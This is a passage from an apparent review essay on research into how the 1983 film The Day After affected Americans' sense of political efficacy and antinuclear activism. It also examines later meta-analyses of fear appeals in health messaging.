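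Other people rushed to answer Gergen's question, so many viewers heard about possible remedies as well as the threat. Freeze groups obtained advance copies, sent out organizing kits and encouraged local members to hold viewing parties. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. ABC refused to carry one new group's advertisement for a toll-free number during the film or for 48 hours afterwards. Viewers who kept watching after the film saw George Shultz, the Secretary of State, say that the government already had a policy for preventing nuclear war, which was to deter one while seeking reductions in weapons. Depending on where they watched, viewers might have been offered a freeze, the existing policy or no remedy.

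Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed the same people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was more on people's minds. They thought they were less likely to survive one and had less desire to, and their emotional reactions were more passive. They also had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent a war. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

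Many of the changes appeared in the whole sample, including people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the publicity and controversy had contributed to the effect, which is plausible because the film had been in the news for so long. But changes shared by viewers and nonviewers can have other causes. The first questionnaire may have set people thinking about nuclear war, and world events may have affected them too. Three days after the broadcast, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles in Geneva. The stronger intentions among viewers are better evidence that the film itself had an effect, but viewers had chosen to watch, and people who make that choice may be readier to respond to a film about nuclear war.

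Steyaert and colleagues (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, had predicted the opposite. They reasoned that the film would frighten viewers without giving them a clear way to remove the threat, and that their intention to act would therefore fall. Witte's EPPM would predict much the same. The researchers tested 63 undergraduates before and after the film and gave questionnaires to another 316 students who had not seen it.

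Steyaert and colleagues hypothesised that a threat without a remedy weakens the intention to act. The summary of their results covers attitudes and reports neither a fall nor a rise in intentions, so anyone who cites the work as evidence for that claim is citing a hypothesis rather than a finding. Viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons after the film, while nonviewers unexpectedly became more favourable towards nuclear warfare. The researchers suggested that the publicity had made nonviewers think about nuclear war, but less grimly because they had not seen the film's images. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and most other studies of the film found nothing similar.

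### Did efficacy really fall?

The fall in efficacy that Schofield and Pavelchak reported is in some doubt. Fiske reviewed the research on the film in 1986 and wrote that it had essentially no effect on people's sense of personal political efficacy about war and peace. Her sources included two earlier reports by Schofield and Pavelchak. For a national survey, *Before and After "The Day After"*, Adams and colleagues (1984) interviewed people by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, 510 before it and 418 after. They also found no significant change in efficacy, in support for a freeze, or in how likely or how severe people thought a nuclear war would be.

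Differences between the surveys could account for this. Adams and colleagues compared people before the film with people after it, and with groups of that size they could easily have missed a real shift of five percentage points. Schofield and Pavelchak went back to the same respondents, which is more sensitive. Timing may matter more. If most of the drop in people's sense of efficacy came during the weeks of alarming publicity, comparing people telephoned an hour before the film with people telephoned an hour after it would show little change. Schofield and Pavelchak had started two weeks earlier. Efficacy probably did fall among the people they surveyed, but nobody has shown that it fell across the country.

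Nelson and Slem (1984), in *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, found a sharper difference between viewers and nonviewers. They gave 370 students a questionnaire eight days before the film and ten days after, without explaining why. Only the students who had watched became significantly more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of its harmful effects. So a vivid film could still raise perceived severity, at least among students, even though most Americans already expected the worst. The film did not change the students' attitudes to arms control, which Nelson and Slem thought also rested on beliefs it did not address, such as what the Soviet Union wanted and whether superiority in weapons mattered.

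The one significant change in the national survey favoured Ronald Reagan. Before the film, 47 percent of people declined to say whether a nuclear war was more likely under Reagan or Walter Mondale, who was seeking the Democratic nomination. Afterwards, 58 percent declined. In a later article, *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), the research team called this a rally-round-the-flag effect. In PMT terms, viewers had seen the threat, and some may have accepted the response offered by Shultz, the most prominent person to offer one that night.

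### Letters, calls and enquiries

Survey respondents can easily say they intend to act, so several researchers looked for evidence that people had acted. Crossen and colleagues checked communications to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and concluded that the film had not mobilized a new crusade. Fiske likewise reported no flood of letters or calls to the government, the networks or the newspapers.

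Overpeck's history describes a stronger public reaction. The White House received so many calls that its operators needed a day to count them, and ABC reported about 1,000, mostly in favour of the film. More than 500 people attended a candlelight vigil in Lawrence. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a tiny fraction of a television audience can overwhelm a switchboard. A thousand calls from 100 million viewers is one call for every 100,000 people.

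We can infer little about viewers' intentions from the calls. If the film had made one viewer in a hundred readier to act, that would have been a million people, and nearly all of them could have acted without calling, or put off acting until the feeling passed.

Not every call was a protest, either. *Telephone Call Tally Sheets (Comments)* (1983), held by the Reagan Library, shows the typed headings under which White House operators sorted callers. One heading was for people who opposed nuclear war and supported the president's efforts to reduce arms, another was for people who opposed both nuclear war and the president, and a third was for fear caused by the film. Counting all these calls as antinuclear activism would have included some of Reagan's supporters.

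The clearest response was a search for information. Fiske reported that viewers called an antinuclear toll-free number given on television and contacted Physicians for Social Responsibility and similar groups, mainly to learn more rather than to join in. Peace Magazine (1983) described many calls to a Canadian peace office on the Monday after the broadcast. Some callers had thought about the issue for a long time without acting, while others had not known what to do until someone suggested a number to call. The callers it described already cared about the issue and now had a prompt to act. However, the newsletter gave no count, and its support for the peace movement may have coloured its account.

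The mass distress that many commentators feared did not occur either. Physicians had cleared their schedules and volunteers had staffed telephone lines for upset viewers, but few people called. One operator in the Washington area told a reporter that people had "a thoughtful reaction, not a panicked one". The film presented a threat without a remedy, and it seems to have produced neither the paralysis that one side expected nor the mass movement that the other hoped for.

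### Why would intentions rise while efficacy fell?

Schofield and Pavelchak found that a film made viewers feel less effective but more willing to act against nuclear war. This is hard to explain by efficacy alone, since people who feel less effective should then be less willing to act.

The result is consistent with PMT as a whole only if beliefs about the threat rose enough to compensate. The woman in the earlier example rated the probability of war at 0.3 and the response efficacy of a freeze campaign at 0.2. If the film cut her efficacy rating to 0.15, her estimate of the probability would have to rise to 0.4 to keep the product the same. Severity ratings could not rise enough to compensate because they were already near the maximum. Schofield and Pavelchak reported that estimates of the probability of war changed, but Adams and colleagues found no change, so it is uncertain whether the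 compensation took place.

Average efficacy can also fall while average intention rises without any individual feeling less effective and becoming more willing to act. This would happen if, of every 100 people, 40 came away feeling more helpless and no more inclined to act, 15 felt as effective as before and decided to join a group, and the rest did not change. Comparing each respondent's change in efficacy with their change in intention would show whether this happened.

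Another possible explanation is salience. A person can favour a freeze and think a letter might do some good, yet write nothing because she rarely thinks about nuclear war. A widely debated film makes her think about it for a week or two. During that time her opinions can affect what she plans to do, even though they haven't changed and her confidence that a letter would help may have dropped a little. Fiske took this view of the film, arguing that attention to an issue strengthens people's existing reactions, whatever they are, and makes them readier to act on them.

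Much of the evidence fits the idea that films about nuclear war remind people of their opinions without giving them new ones. Cross and Saxe (1984) surveyed 435 people in the Boston area for their study of the film *The Day After*, and Fiske lists them among several researchers who found that people spent more time thinking about nuclear war after it. The increase also appeared in people who hadn't watched the film, as expected if publicity caused it, and faded within several weeks. More than a dozen reports found no change in policy preferences. Granberg and Faye (1972) found that an earlier film, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, made viewers more anxious and more alert to the issue but did not change their policy preferences.

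Fox and Schofield's experiment strengthens the case considerably. They deliberately changed salience, and both intentions and petition signatures increased. The film changed salience, fear, images of war and perhaps efficacy all at once, so their effects can't be separated. The studies complement each other because the experiment was controlled but involved only 111 students, while the film reached a national audience.

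Miller and Quarles (1984), in *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, interviewed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the film and 232 after it. Watching it led people to name nuclear issues as a main concern. But when the interviewers asked people to compare nuclear war with inflation, unemployment, crime and American military involvement abroad, watching the film made no difference to how important they rated nuclear war. This suggests that the film had a weak influence, enough to bring the issue to mind but not to move it ahead of the others.

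The salience explanation also fits either result. If intentions rise, the film reminded people of what they wanted to do, and if they don't, people had no strong wish to act in the first place. The explanation would be more convincing if someone had predicted which people would act and in which direction. Lifton could also interpret the rise in intentions as a sign that the film had broken through the numbing, though the passive and hopeless feelings that Schofield and Pavelchak recorded hardly match what he meant. Salience need not replace efficacy as an explanation. Fiske thought activists had both, and a person thinking hard about nuclear war still has to decide whether anything is worth doing.

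On Fiske's account, salience cannot determine the direction in which people act. Overpeck describes two families whom a television news programme followed during the broadcast. The Bartons, who supported a freeze, thought the film would shock complacent people into acting. The Levys, who supported deterrence, called it propaganda and said it had changed nothing. Reagan watched the film and wrote later that it left him "greatly depressed". He ordered his officials to speed up research on missile defence, which he thought was the best hope of preventing a war, and went on deploying new missiles in Europe to bring the Soviet government back to negotiations. He probably had better grounds than most viewers for believing that his actions would count, and the film led him to pursue the remedies he already believed in.

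## Which belief about efficacy goes with activism?

In *The threat of nuclear war* (1983), Tyler and McGraw compared activists, who campaigned against nuclear weapons, with survivalists, who built shelters, stored food and water, or planned how to get their families out. As Fiske described the results, both groups thought a nuclear war relatively likely. The activists believed that people could prevent a nuclear war but not survive one, and the survivalists believed the opposite.

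Each group's behaviour makes sense given its beliefs. In PMT terms, the groups roughly agreed about the probability of war but disagreed about which response would work. A message that only made war seem more likely could lead one reader to sign a petition and another to build a shelter. The comparison does not show that the beliefs came first, since a family that has paid for a shelter has a motive to think it would work.

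The survivalists also scored low on political efficacy, which fits their view that nobody could prevent a war. More surprisingly, they scored low on internal locus of control, the general belief that one controls what happens in one's own life. They held historical forces responsible for the danger, whereas the activists thought that governments created it and that citizens could and should reduce it. The survivalists had done more about nuclear war than nearly anyone else and did not report much worry about it, although their answers about control alone would have made them seem helpless. The general questions did not measure the belief that seems to have mattered for what they did, that a shelter would keep them alive.

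Researchers in the 1980s used the word "efficacy" for several beliefs, some about life in general, some about politics and some about nuclear war. Their results depend a good deal on which belief they measured.

### From control over life to control over the bomb

Locus of control, the broadest of these beliefs, was nearly useless for predicting activism. Schatz cited a 1983 review by Klandermans of 30 studies that had examined its relation to social and political action. Nineteen found no relation. Five found that people with a stronger sense of control were more active, four found they were less active, and two had contradictory results.

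General political efficacy did somewhat better. Many researchers measured it with a short scale that Campbell and colleagues had written to study voting in the 1952 presidential election. One of its statements was that public officials don't care much what people like the respondent think. Answers to that might not predict antinuclear activism, because a person may believe that officials listen to her about roads and schools but that nothing she does will affect relations with the Soviet Union.

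Schatz explained the weak results by the principle of compatibility, which the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein had developed for attitudes. Under this principle, two measures correlate strongly only if they are about equally specific. For example, according to Darland, Werner had already found that how active people were on abortion was related to their scores on the political part of the standard locus of control scale, but not to their total scores.

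An invented example shows how much a mismatched measure can weaken a correlation. Suppose a person's political efficacy score is the average of her beliefs about four issues, one of them nuclear war, and beliefs about any two issues correlate at 0.30. The average will then correlate at 0.69 with the belief about nuclear war. If that belief correlates at 0.40 with antinuclear activism, and the other three are related to activism only through it, the general score will correlate with activism at 0.69 × 0.40, or about 0.28. A researcher needs roughly twice as many people to detect a correlation of 0.28 as to detect one of 0.40.

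The obvious remedy was to ask specifically about nuclear efficacy, the belief that one's actions can reduce the threat of nuclear war. Schatz considered the earlier research generally consistent with the principle. Of eight studies that had measured nuclear efficacy, five found that it went with activism (Tyler and McGraw, Oskamp and colleagues, Dyal and Morris, Rounds and Erdahl, and Kanofsky). In two, the results depended on the kind of behaviour, and one, by Pavelchak and Schofield, found no significant relation.

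This tally of five positive results out of eight is hardly better than the one for general political efficacy, which is three out of five. The second count combines the studies of political efficacy already described with Lyon and Russo, who also found a positive relation but did not report which questions they asked. Both counts leave out the petition study credited to Lee and Schofield, which may duplicate another entry. Such counts also ignore how large each study was and how strong a relation it found.

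Studies that measured both beliefs in the same people are more informative. Tyler and McGraw used four general questions about political efficacy and a separate scale about whether war was preventable. Both scores were associated with antinuclear behaviour, but the association was stronger for preventability. Fox and Schofield also found a stronger association for nuclear efficacy than for political efficacy. Neither pair tested whether the difference between the two associations was larger than chance would produce, so Schatz designed a study to do that.

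### "I can" and "it can be done"

Schatz also suspected that researchers had been confusing the impersonal belief that political action works with the personal belief that one's own action works. Each belief can be about politics in general or about a single issue, which gives four kinds of efficacy. The table illustrates them with petitions.

| | Politics in general | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
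| Personal | My signing petitions can change how the country is run | My signing petitions can reduce the threat of nuclear war |
| Impersonal | Petitions can change how the country is run | Petitions can reduce the threat of nuclear war |

The participants were 390 psychology students at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, who thought the study was about how people see the government. Schatz did not experimentally vary their beliefs, but each student answered questions about only one of the four kinds of efficacy. A third of the students reported their activism on nuclear war, a third on the environment, and a third on cuts to the university's budget. That left about 32 students for each kind of efficacy on each issue.

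Every student filled in two efficacy scales. One had five broad statements about influencing the government, and the other had 16 statements that each named an action, such as phoning an official or attending a rally. On the activism questionnaire, students reported how often they had done each of the same 16 actions in the past six months, from "never" to "over 20 times".

In a pilot study with 153 students, Schatz's broad statements about impersonal nuclear efficacy had a reliability of 0.08. Reliability is near 1 when people answer related statements consistently and near 0 when their answers have almost nothing in common, so those statements were not measuring a single belief. Schatz wrote new ones and tested them on another 68 students, and in the main study all the nuclear scales reached about 0.85 or higher. Only 22 of the 256 articles from 1987 onwards that Kause and colleagues collected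 used validated scales to measure beliefs about nuclear weapons. Some of the disagreement over efficacy may therefore come from questions that did not measure beliefs reliably.

To compare political with nuclear efficacy, Schatz fitted an equation of this form:

*activism = a + b(efficacy) + c(type) + d(efficacy × type)*

Here *type* is 1 for students asked about political efficacy and −1 for those asked about nuclear efficacy. An extra point of efficacy therefore goes with *b + d* more activism in the first group and *b − d* in the second. If the two beliefs predict activism equally well, *d* is zero.

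Among students who answered personal statements, nuclear efficacy predicted antinuclear activism better than political efficacy did. If the two beliefs predicted activism equally well, a gap as large as the one on the scale that named actions would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand studies. Among students who answered impersonal statements, believing that somebody could reduce the nuclear threat predicted activism no better than believing that somebody could influence the government.

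The evidence that personal nuclear efficacy predicted activism better than impersonal nuclear efficacy is weaker. The three tests of that comparison gave F values between 3.28 and 3.90, or p-values of about 0.05 to 0.07, close to the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

On the five broad statements about politics, students given the impersonal version averaged 3.90 out of 5 for efficacy, and those given the personal version averaged 3.30. So many students believed in political action but were unsure of their own part in it. Such people may already accept a campaigner's claim that petitions work.

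The pattern did not fully hold for the other two issues. For the environment, issue-specific efficacy again predicted activism better than political efficacy, but the personal wording made no difference. For the university budget, neither distinction mattered, and political efficacy tended to be the slightly better predictor. Schatz reasoned that students could improve a state university's finances only by influencing politicians, so a question about the budget repeated the question about politics. That is sensible up to a point, but it looks like an explanation fitted to the result afterwards. Students can't dismantle nuclear weapons themselves either, so by the same reasoning nuclear efficacy should have added little to political efficacy.

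Schatz also gives conflicting results for general political activism. In the results chapter, Schatz reports that impersonal beliefs predicted it better than personal ones, but in the discussion chapter reports the opposite.

With 32 students in a group, an observed correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true value from 0.18 to 0.72. Students also reported less activism on nuclear war than on the other issues, and by 1991 the subject had faded from public attention. When most people in a sample have done little or nothing, a few very active ones can change a correlation substantially. The result for personal nuclear efficacy is the clearest comparison of these beliefs from the period, but it still needs to be replicated on a second campus.

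### One person or many?

In 1988 McKenzie-Mohr and Dyal proposed that activism would be more closely associated with collective efficacy, the belief that people acting together can bring about a result, than with belief in one's own influence. Their reason was that hardly anyone expects to prevent a nuclear war alone. Schatz saw no theoretical reason to expect this pattern, since someone who felt able to change things alone would have an unusually strong sense of efficacy and might be unusually active.

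Kanofsky's (1990) dissertation, *The possibility of nuclear war*, measured both beliefs using questionnaires from 67 women and 49 men who were better educated than the average American. Antinuclear behaviour had a correlation of 0.31 with individual efficacy and 0.29 with collective efficacy. The difference is too small to tell which correlation is stronger, because in a sample of 116 either figure could easily be off by 0.15.

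The two beliefs had a correlation of 0.77 with each other, so for practical purposes Kanofsky had measured the same thing twice, and each belief can add very little to what the other predicts. Individual efficacy alone had a correlation of 0.31 with what people did. With both beliefs in one equation, the correlation between the best prediction and what people did (the multiple correlation) was 0.32.

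Schatz thought the wording of the questions might explain the near tie. A person who agrees that she can have an impact on the political process may be thinking of what she can do by joining a group, so questions about "I" can cover group action as well as individual action. Questions about citizens working together cover only group action. If so, Kanofsky's individual scale partly measured collective efficacy, and we can learn little from the near tie about which belief goes with activism.

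Kanofsky also found that people with stronger efficacy beliefs, of either kind, were more distressed about nuclear war. This counts against the hope that a sense of efficacy will calm people. It fits the suggestion that people who feel helpless stop dwelling on the danger, since those who see a way to help may be better able to tolerate the distress. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that distressed people joined campaigns and came to believe through them that campaigning works.

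In *Determinants and Distinguishing Variables of Pro-Disarmament Behavior and Responsible Environmental Behavior* (1992), Nemiroff and McKenzie-Mohr found that the belief that particular tactics work, which they called tactical efficacy, distinguished peace activists from inactive people, but perceived collective control did not. This agrees better with Schatz than with Kanofsky, because Schatz's clearest results also came from the scale that named specific actions.

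The contradiction with Kanofsky may be smaller than it looks. "Collective control" could mean that citizens together can control the arms race, which is a far stronger claim than saying their efforts can make war somewhat less likely. A peace activist in 1990 could doubt the stronger claim and keep going to meetings because they believed the weaker one. Samples of this size can also give different results by chance.

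Nemiroff (1990), in a thesis with the same title, tried to explain why people acted on their concern about the environment but not on their concern about the arms race. She surveyed randomly chosen adults in Kitchener-Waterloo, Canada, by telephone. Compared with people asked about the environment, those asked about the arms race thought that tactics were less likely to work, that they had less skill and that people collectively had less control, all of which are beliefs about efficacy. They also saw less of a threat, felt less morally responsible and reported less encouragement from other people. Because all six factors differed in the same direction, the comparison can't show which of them kept people from acting.

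In the thesis, activists were less likely than others to say that circumstances prevented them from taking part, but in the article the groups did not differ on this.

McKenzie-Mohr and colleagues examined threat and control again in another 1992 study, which Kause and colleagues list among those based on Richard Lazarus's theory of stress and coping. In that theory, people under stress judge how serious the threat is and what they can do about it. They tend to work on the problem if they think they can change the situation, and on their feelings if they don't. For nuclear war, the theory predicts that a sense of threat will lead to activism mainly among people who also feel some control. PMT makes much the same prediction when its two appraisals interact.

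Earlier research by McKenzie and Dyal suggests that the answer may also depend on the activity. They distinguished gathering information and discussing the issue from demonstrating, and their results for nuclear efficacy varied with the behaviour they measured. This seems reasonable, since people can read about nuclear weapons out of curiosity but are probably less likely to demonstrate without some hope that it will help.

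Even the best sets of predictors leave a lot unexplained. In a survey of 511 members of two antinuclear groups, the multiple correlation was 0.62, so the predictors together accounted for about 38 percent of the variance. That is high for research on political behaviour, but it does not show which beliefs matter most. Everyone in the sample had already joined, so the survey can help explain why some members do more than others, which may have little to do with why most people never join.

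People may also need to be dissatisfied before a sense of efficacy leads them to act. Darland cited a 1977 study by Marsh, who found that people were most willing to protest when they had a strong sense of political efficacy and little trust in the authorities. People with high efficacy and high trust were unwilling because they were content with how the government was handling things. An American who trusted the president to prevent a nuclear war could feel capable of writing to him but see no need to do so.

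### The strongest contrary result

In *The Correlates of Antinuclear Activism* (2000), Fox-Cardamone, Hinkle and Hogue found that attitude predicted action and efficacy did not. They based the study on Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour. In the theory's standard form, people's intentions depend on their attitude to an action, whether they think others would approve (the subjective norm) and how much control they feel they have over doing it. The researchers modified this model and measured efficacy.

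Several features of this study make it hard to dismiss. The participants stated their beliefs before they had the chance to act, so those acts cannot have produced the beliefs. The researchers also gave people real opportunities to act, whereas Schatz had relied on memory. The efficacy questions concerned antinuclear action, so a vague scale about politics in general can't explain the result. The principle of compatibility held for the attitude measures, so the method could evidently detect relations of the kind Schatz had in mind, but it did not detect one for efficacy.

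Efficacy might still affect action through attitude, and an equation that includes attitude could then hide the effect completely. Suppose, for illustration, that efficacy correlates at 0.60 with attitude, attitude correlates at 0.50 with action, and efficacy affects action only by making people favour it. Efficacy will then correlate with action at 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, about what Kanofsky found. For the same people, efficacy's coefficient will be exactly zero in an equation that also includes attitude.

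The same numbers would also appear if efficacy had no effect and favouring an action made people believe that it works. People often expect the things they like to succeed. Telling the two explanations apart would require an experiment that changes people's sense of efficacy and measures whether their attitudes and actions change too.

The subjective norm did not predict anything either, although Fiske had reported that activists saw support for their actions among friends and family, and Nemiroff and McKenzie-Mohr found that social influences distinguished activists from others. So the study conflicts with research on social influence as well as research on efficacy. Perhaps attitude absorbs the effect of other people's opinions too. It is equally possible that researchers who compared activists with everyone else were recording an effect of activism, because people who join a peace group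 soon have friends who approve of peace groups.

This one result seems to deserve more weight than any single survey that measured beliefs and past activism at the same time. It undercuts the claim that efficacy makes people act beyond the effect of how much they favour the action, though it doesn't show that efficacy is irrelevant.

### Does activism create the belief?

Schatz asked students what they believed now and what they had done over the previous six months, so strictly the study shows that activism predicts later efficacy beliefs. The usual reading, that efficacy beliefs predict activism, assumes that the students' beliefs had been much the same half a year earlier.

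The features that made Schatz's study precise may have made this worse. A student who had signed a petition against nuclear weapons in the spring had to say whether signing petitions could help her to reduce the threat of nuclear war, and it would be odd to answer no. The more closely an efficacy statement matches the action, the more directly the memory of the action bears on the answer. Past activism should also affect agreement with "I can" more than with "it is possible", and nuclear efficacy more than political efficacy, which is the pattern Schatz found for nuclear war. The principle of compatibility predicts this pattern whether beliefs lead to behaviour or the reverse.

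Schatz varied the order of the questions so that half the students reported their activism before their beliefs. The order made little difference to average scores, but he did not test whether it changed the relation between belief and activism, which is where an effect of remembering their activism would appear.

Age may also explain some of the link between efficacy beliefs and activism, because the comparison of efficacy beliefs did not hold it constant. Age correlated at 0.57 with antinuclear activism, compared with 0.29 for environmental activism and 0.12 for activism over the budget. Schatz attributed this to the nuclear issue being less salient to younger students. An older student in 1991 might have marched for the freeze in the early 1980s and kept from those years both a habit of activism and a belief that it helps.

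Activism could also lower people's sense of efficacy. Someone who has written twenty letters and received only form replies may doubt that letters work. If the most experienced activists tend to be disappointed, a one-time survey will underestimate how hopeful they were when they started. The direction of the error is therefore unclear.

Studies that followed the same people from before they first took part in activism would help a great deal, and experiments that raised the sense of efficacy in some of them would help more. Research on nuclear attitudes has included few of either. Only nine of the articles that Kause and colleagues collected dealt with activists. Schatz acknowledged that his research concerned existing differences and could not show how to induce a sense of efficacy. He nevertheless concluded that campaigners should make people feel that they have some control over the particular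 issue and that their own actions count, which is reasonable advice, though his study did not test it.

### Is it rational to believe in one's own influence?

Another problem with telling people that their own actions count is that it may not be true. Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*, used decision theory to trace inaction to a sense that individual action does not matter. They added that this sense can stop people from recognizing real threats. Someone who would do the same thing whether an alarm was true or false has no reason to learn to tell the difference. They concluded that education about the nuclear danger would probably fail unless it also gave people a sense of personal efficacy.

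Whether such education would be honest depends on what one person can do. Suppose, for illustration, that Congress will adopt a freeze if it receives 100,000 letters. A woman deciding whether to write thinks any number of other letters between 50,000 and 150,000 is about equally likely. Her letter matters only if exactly 99,999 other people write, which has about a one in 100,000 chance of happening. If a freeze would lower the probability of nuclear war by one percentage point, her letter lowers it by one in ten million on average. If a war would kill 200 million people, as in the earlier example, her letter, which costs her a stamp, saves 20 lives on average.

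The result depends heavily on her uncertainty about how many others will write. If she is sure that only 20,000 people will write, or that 300,000 will, she should expect her letter to change nothing. Real politicians rarely have a fixed threshold, and each extra letter may push them a little, but one person's influence still depends on whether the campaign is anywhere near succeeding. A rational person's belief in her own influence should therefore rise and fall with her belief in the group's. The correlation of 0.77 that Kanofsky found between the two beliefs may partly reflect sound reasoning, as well as loose wording.

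A person's influence also depends on what they do. An organizer who persuades fifty people to write is roughly fifty times as likely to make the difference as any one of them. Efficacy scales that treat all activism alike don't account for this, and neither does the claim that one person can't change anything.

The scales are a poor guide to whether people's beliefs are accurate, because a realist who thinks a tiny chance of saving many lives is worth an evening can give the same answer as an optimist who expects the president to reply. Students in Schatz's study averaged 3.30 out of 5 on the broad statements about personally influencing the government, slightly on the side of agreement. Taken literally, agreement is a claim to noticeable influence over Washington, which would be mistaken for most undergraduates, but many of them probably meant that they could contribute. A seven-point or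 hundred-point scale would not help, because nobody has a feeling that corresponds to one in ten million.

Some activists may not need to believe that their actions will make a difference. The activists in Nemiroff's research felt more morally responsible than other people, and those Tyler and McGraw studied thought that citizens ought to take responsibility for preventing a war. A person can sign a petition because she thinks it would be wrong to leave the work to others, just as people vote in elections they don't expect to decide. She would score low on an efficacy scale, and a researcher relying on that score would wrongly predict that she wouldn't act.

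## Do later studies of fear appeals support the nuclear findings?

Most later experiments on fear appeals concerned smoking, cancer, HIV and other health risks, so they aren't direct evidence of what moves people to act against nuclear war. But the researchers randomly assigned thousands of people to different messages, which was rare in the nuclear studies. Many of them worked from the EPPM, which makes a stronger prediction than PMT about people who see a grave danger and no way to reduce it.

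In the EPPM, someone who reads a frightening message first judges how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial or remote, she ignores the message. Otherwise she becomes afraid and considers whether the recommended action would work and whether she could take it. If she is confident of both, she acts against the threat, which Witte called danger control. If she isn't, she tries to get rid of her fear instead. This is fear control, and Lifton's numbing would count as an example. She may also avoid the subject, deny the danger, or resent the message as manipulative and reject its advice, which psychologists call reactance.

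Both theories expect a message to work best when threat and efficacy are high, but they differ about people without hope. Under Rogers's original product rule, extra threat does nothing for a person who rates efficacy at zero. In the EPPM it makes her less likely to act. A simple formula with this property is

*willingness to act = threat × (efficacy − c)*

where *c* is the level of efficacy at which danger control takes over from fear control. Suppose *c* is 0.3. The woman in the earlier example, who rated a freeze campaign at 0.2, then becomes less willing to act as the threat grows. If she had rated the campaign at 0.4, the same news would make her more willing.

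### Pooling the surveys

Floyd, Prentice-Dunn and Rogers published a meta-analysis of PMT research in 2000, as did Milne, Sheeran and Orbell. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies. According to Balla and Hagger's summary, both found that perceived severity and vulnerability had only small correlations with intentions and behaviour. Self-efficacy and response efficacy tended to have larger correlations, though these varied widely between studies. The perceived cost of acting had a medium-sized negative correlation.

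This is probably the best support for the common summary that efficacy matters more than severity, but it has the same weaknesses as the nuclear surveys. Both teams averaged simple correlations between pairs of measures, so they could not estimate what each belief contributes when the others are held constant. In 2024, Balla and Hagger were still calling for a meta-analysis that did this. Range restriction may also have weakened the correlations for severity, since most people presumably agree that cancer is a terrible disease and so rate its severity similarly.

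### Pooling the experiments

Meta-analyses of experiments usually report an effect size called *d*, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. If *d* is 0.29, the average person in the message group scores higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that stronger fear appeals persuaded people more than weaker ones, and that efficacy statements also increased persuasion. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, included only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) was much broader, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, pooled 158 comparisons and coded information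 about self-efficacy and response efficacy separately.

The table gives their main results. Witte and Allen's figures are correlations that Bigsby and Albarracín converted to *d*.

| Meta-analysis | Groups compared | Outcome | Comparisons | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | With or without a response-efficacy statement | Intentions | 24 | 0.34 |
| Witte and Allen | With or without a self-efficacy statement | Intentions | 21 | 0.35 |
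| Peters and colleagues | More or less threat, when efficacy is high | Behaviour | 6 | 0.31 |
| Peters and colleagues | More or less efficacy, when threat is high | Behaviour | 6 | 0.71 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | More or less frightening, with an efficacy statement | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 92 | 0.43 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | More or less frightening, with no efficacy statement | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 154 | 0.21 |
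| Bigsby and Albarracín | More or less frightening, with positive response-efficacy information | Intentions and behaviour | 81 | 0.35 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | More or less frightening, with no response-efficacy information | Intentions and behaviour | 60 | 0.18 |

Tannenbaum and colleagues found an overall effect of 0.29, and Bigsby and Albarracín found 0.31. The second figure is hardly independent confirmation of the first, because Bigsby and Albarracín started from the earlier list of studies and their own search added only 15 comparisons.

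Individual effects in the larger collection also varied widely, from −1.57, where the frightening message did much worse than its comparison, to 3.01. Chance accounts for some of this, because many samples had fewer than 50 people, but Tannenbaum and colleagues estimated that 85 percent of the variation reflected real differences between studies. The average of 0.29 is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any particular message.

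Severity has only a weak correlation with intentions in surveys, but it can still strengthen them when an experimenter varies it. In 125 of the samples, the more frightening message emphasised how bad the outcome would be without putting more stress on the reader's own risk. These messages had an average effect of 0.23. They clearly strengthened intentions, but the 95% confidence interval for behaviour ran from −0.08 to 0.42, which is compatible with no effect. Messages that emphasised both severity and personal risk had an average effect of 0.39 and did change behaviour. Range restriction would produce this kind of difference between surveys and experiments, although a frightening message often differs from its comparison in other ways too, such as its pictures.

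A message does not seem to need extreme fear to be effective. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared high with moderate fear in 21 samples and found an average difference of −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24. There is no sign here that the stronger messages overwhelmed people on average, as Lifton had feared, though they may have been moderately less effective. Bigsby and Albarracín point to newer studies that track the same person's fear as it changes. In those studies the link between fear and persuasion is curved, which comparisons between groups can miss.

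Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals worked better in samples with more women. The trend implies an effect of about 0.40 for an audience of women and 0.09 for an audience of men. This agrees with what McClenney and Neiss found for women. For men, the trend suggests that frightening messages have little effect, whereas in the arms control experiment they backfired.

### Which kind of efficacy statement helps?

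Bigsby and Albarracín counted a statement that condoms prevent HIV infection as response-efficacy information, and a statement that asking for help would be easy as self-efficacy information. As the table shows, frightening messages had about twice the effect when they included response-efficacy information. Self-efficacy information made little difference, with an effect of 0.29 when messages included it and 0.31 when they didn't. They advised people who design messages to "always include positive response efficacy information."

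This result is consistent with the suspicion that few people stayed out of the antinuclear movement because they felt unable to sign a petition. It conflicts with PMT and the EPPM, according to which a message should address both self-efficacy and response efficacy. But the evidence against self-efficacy statements is limited, because two thirds of the comparisons involved messages with no self-efficacy information, and researchers who did include it nearly always added response-efficacy information as well.

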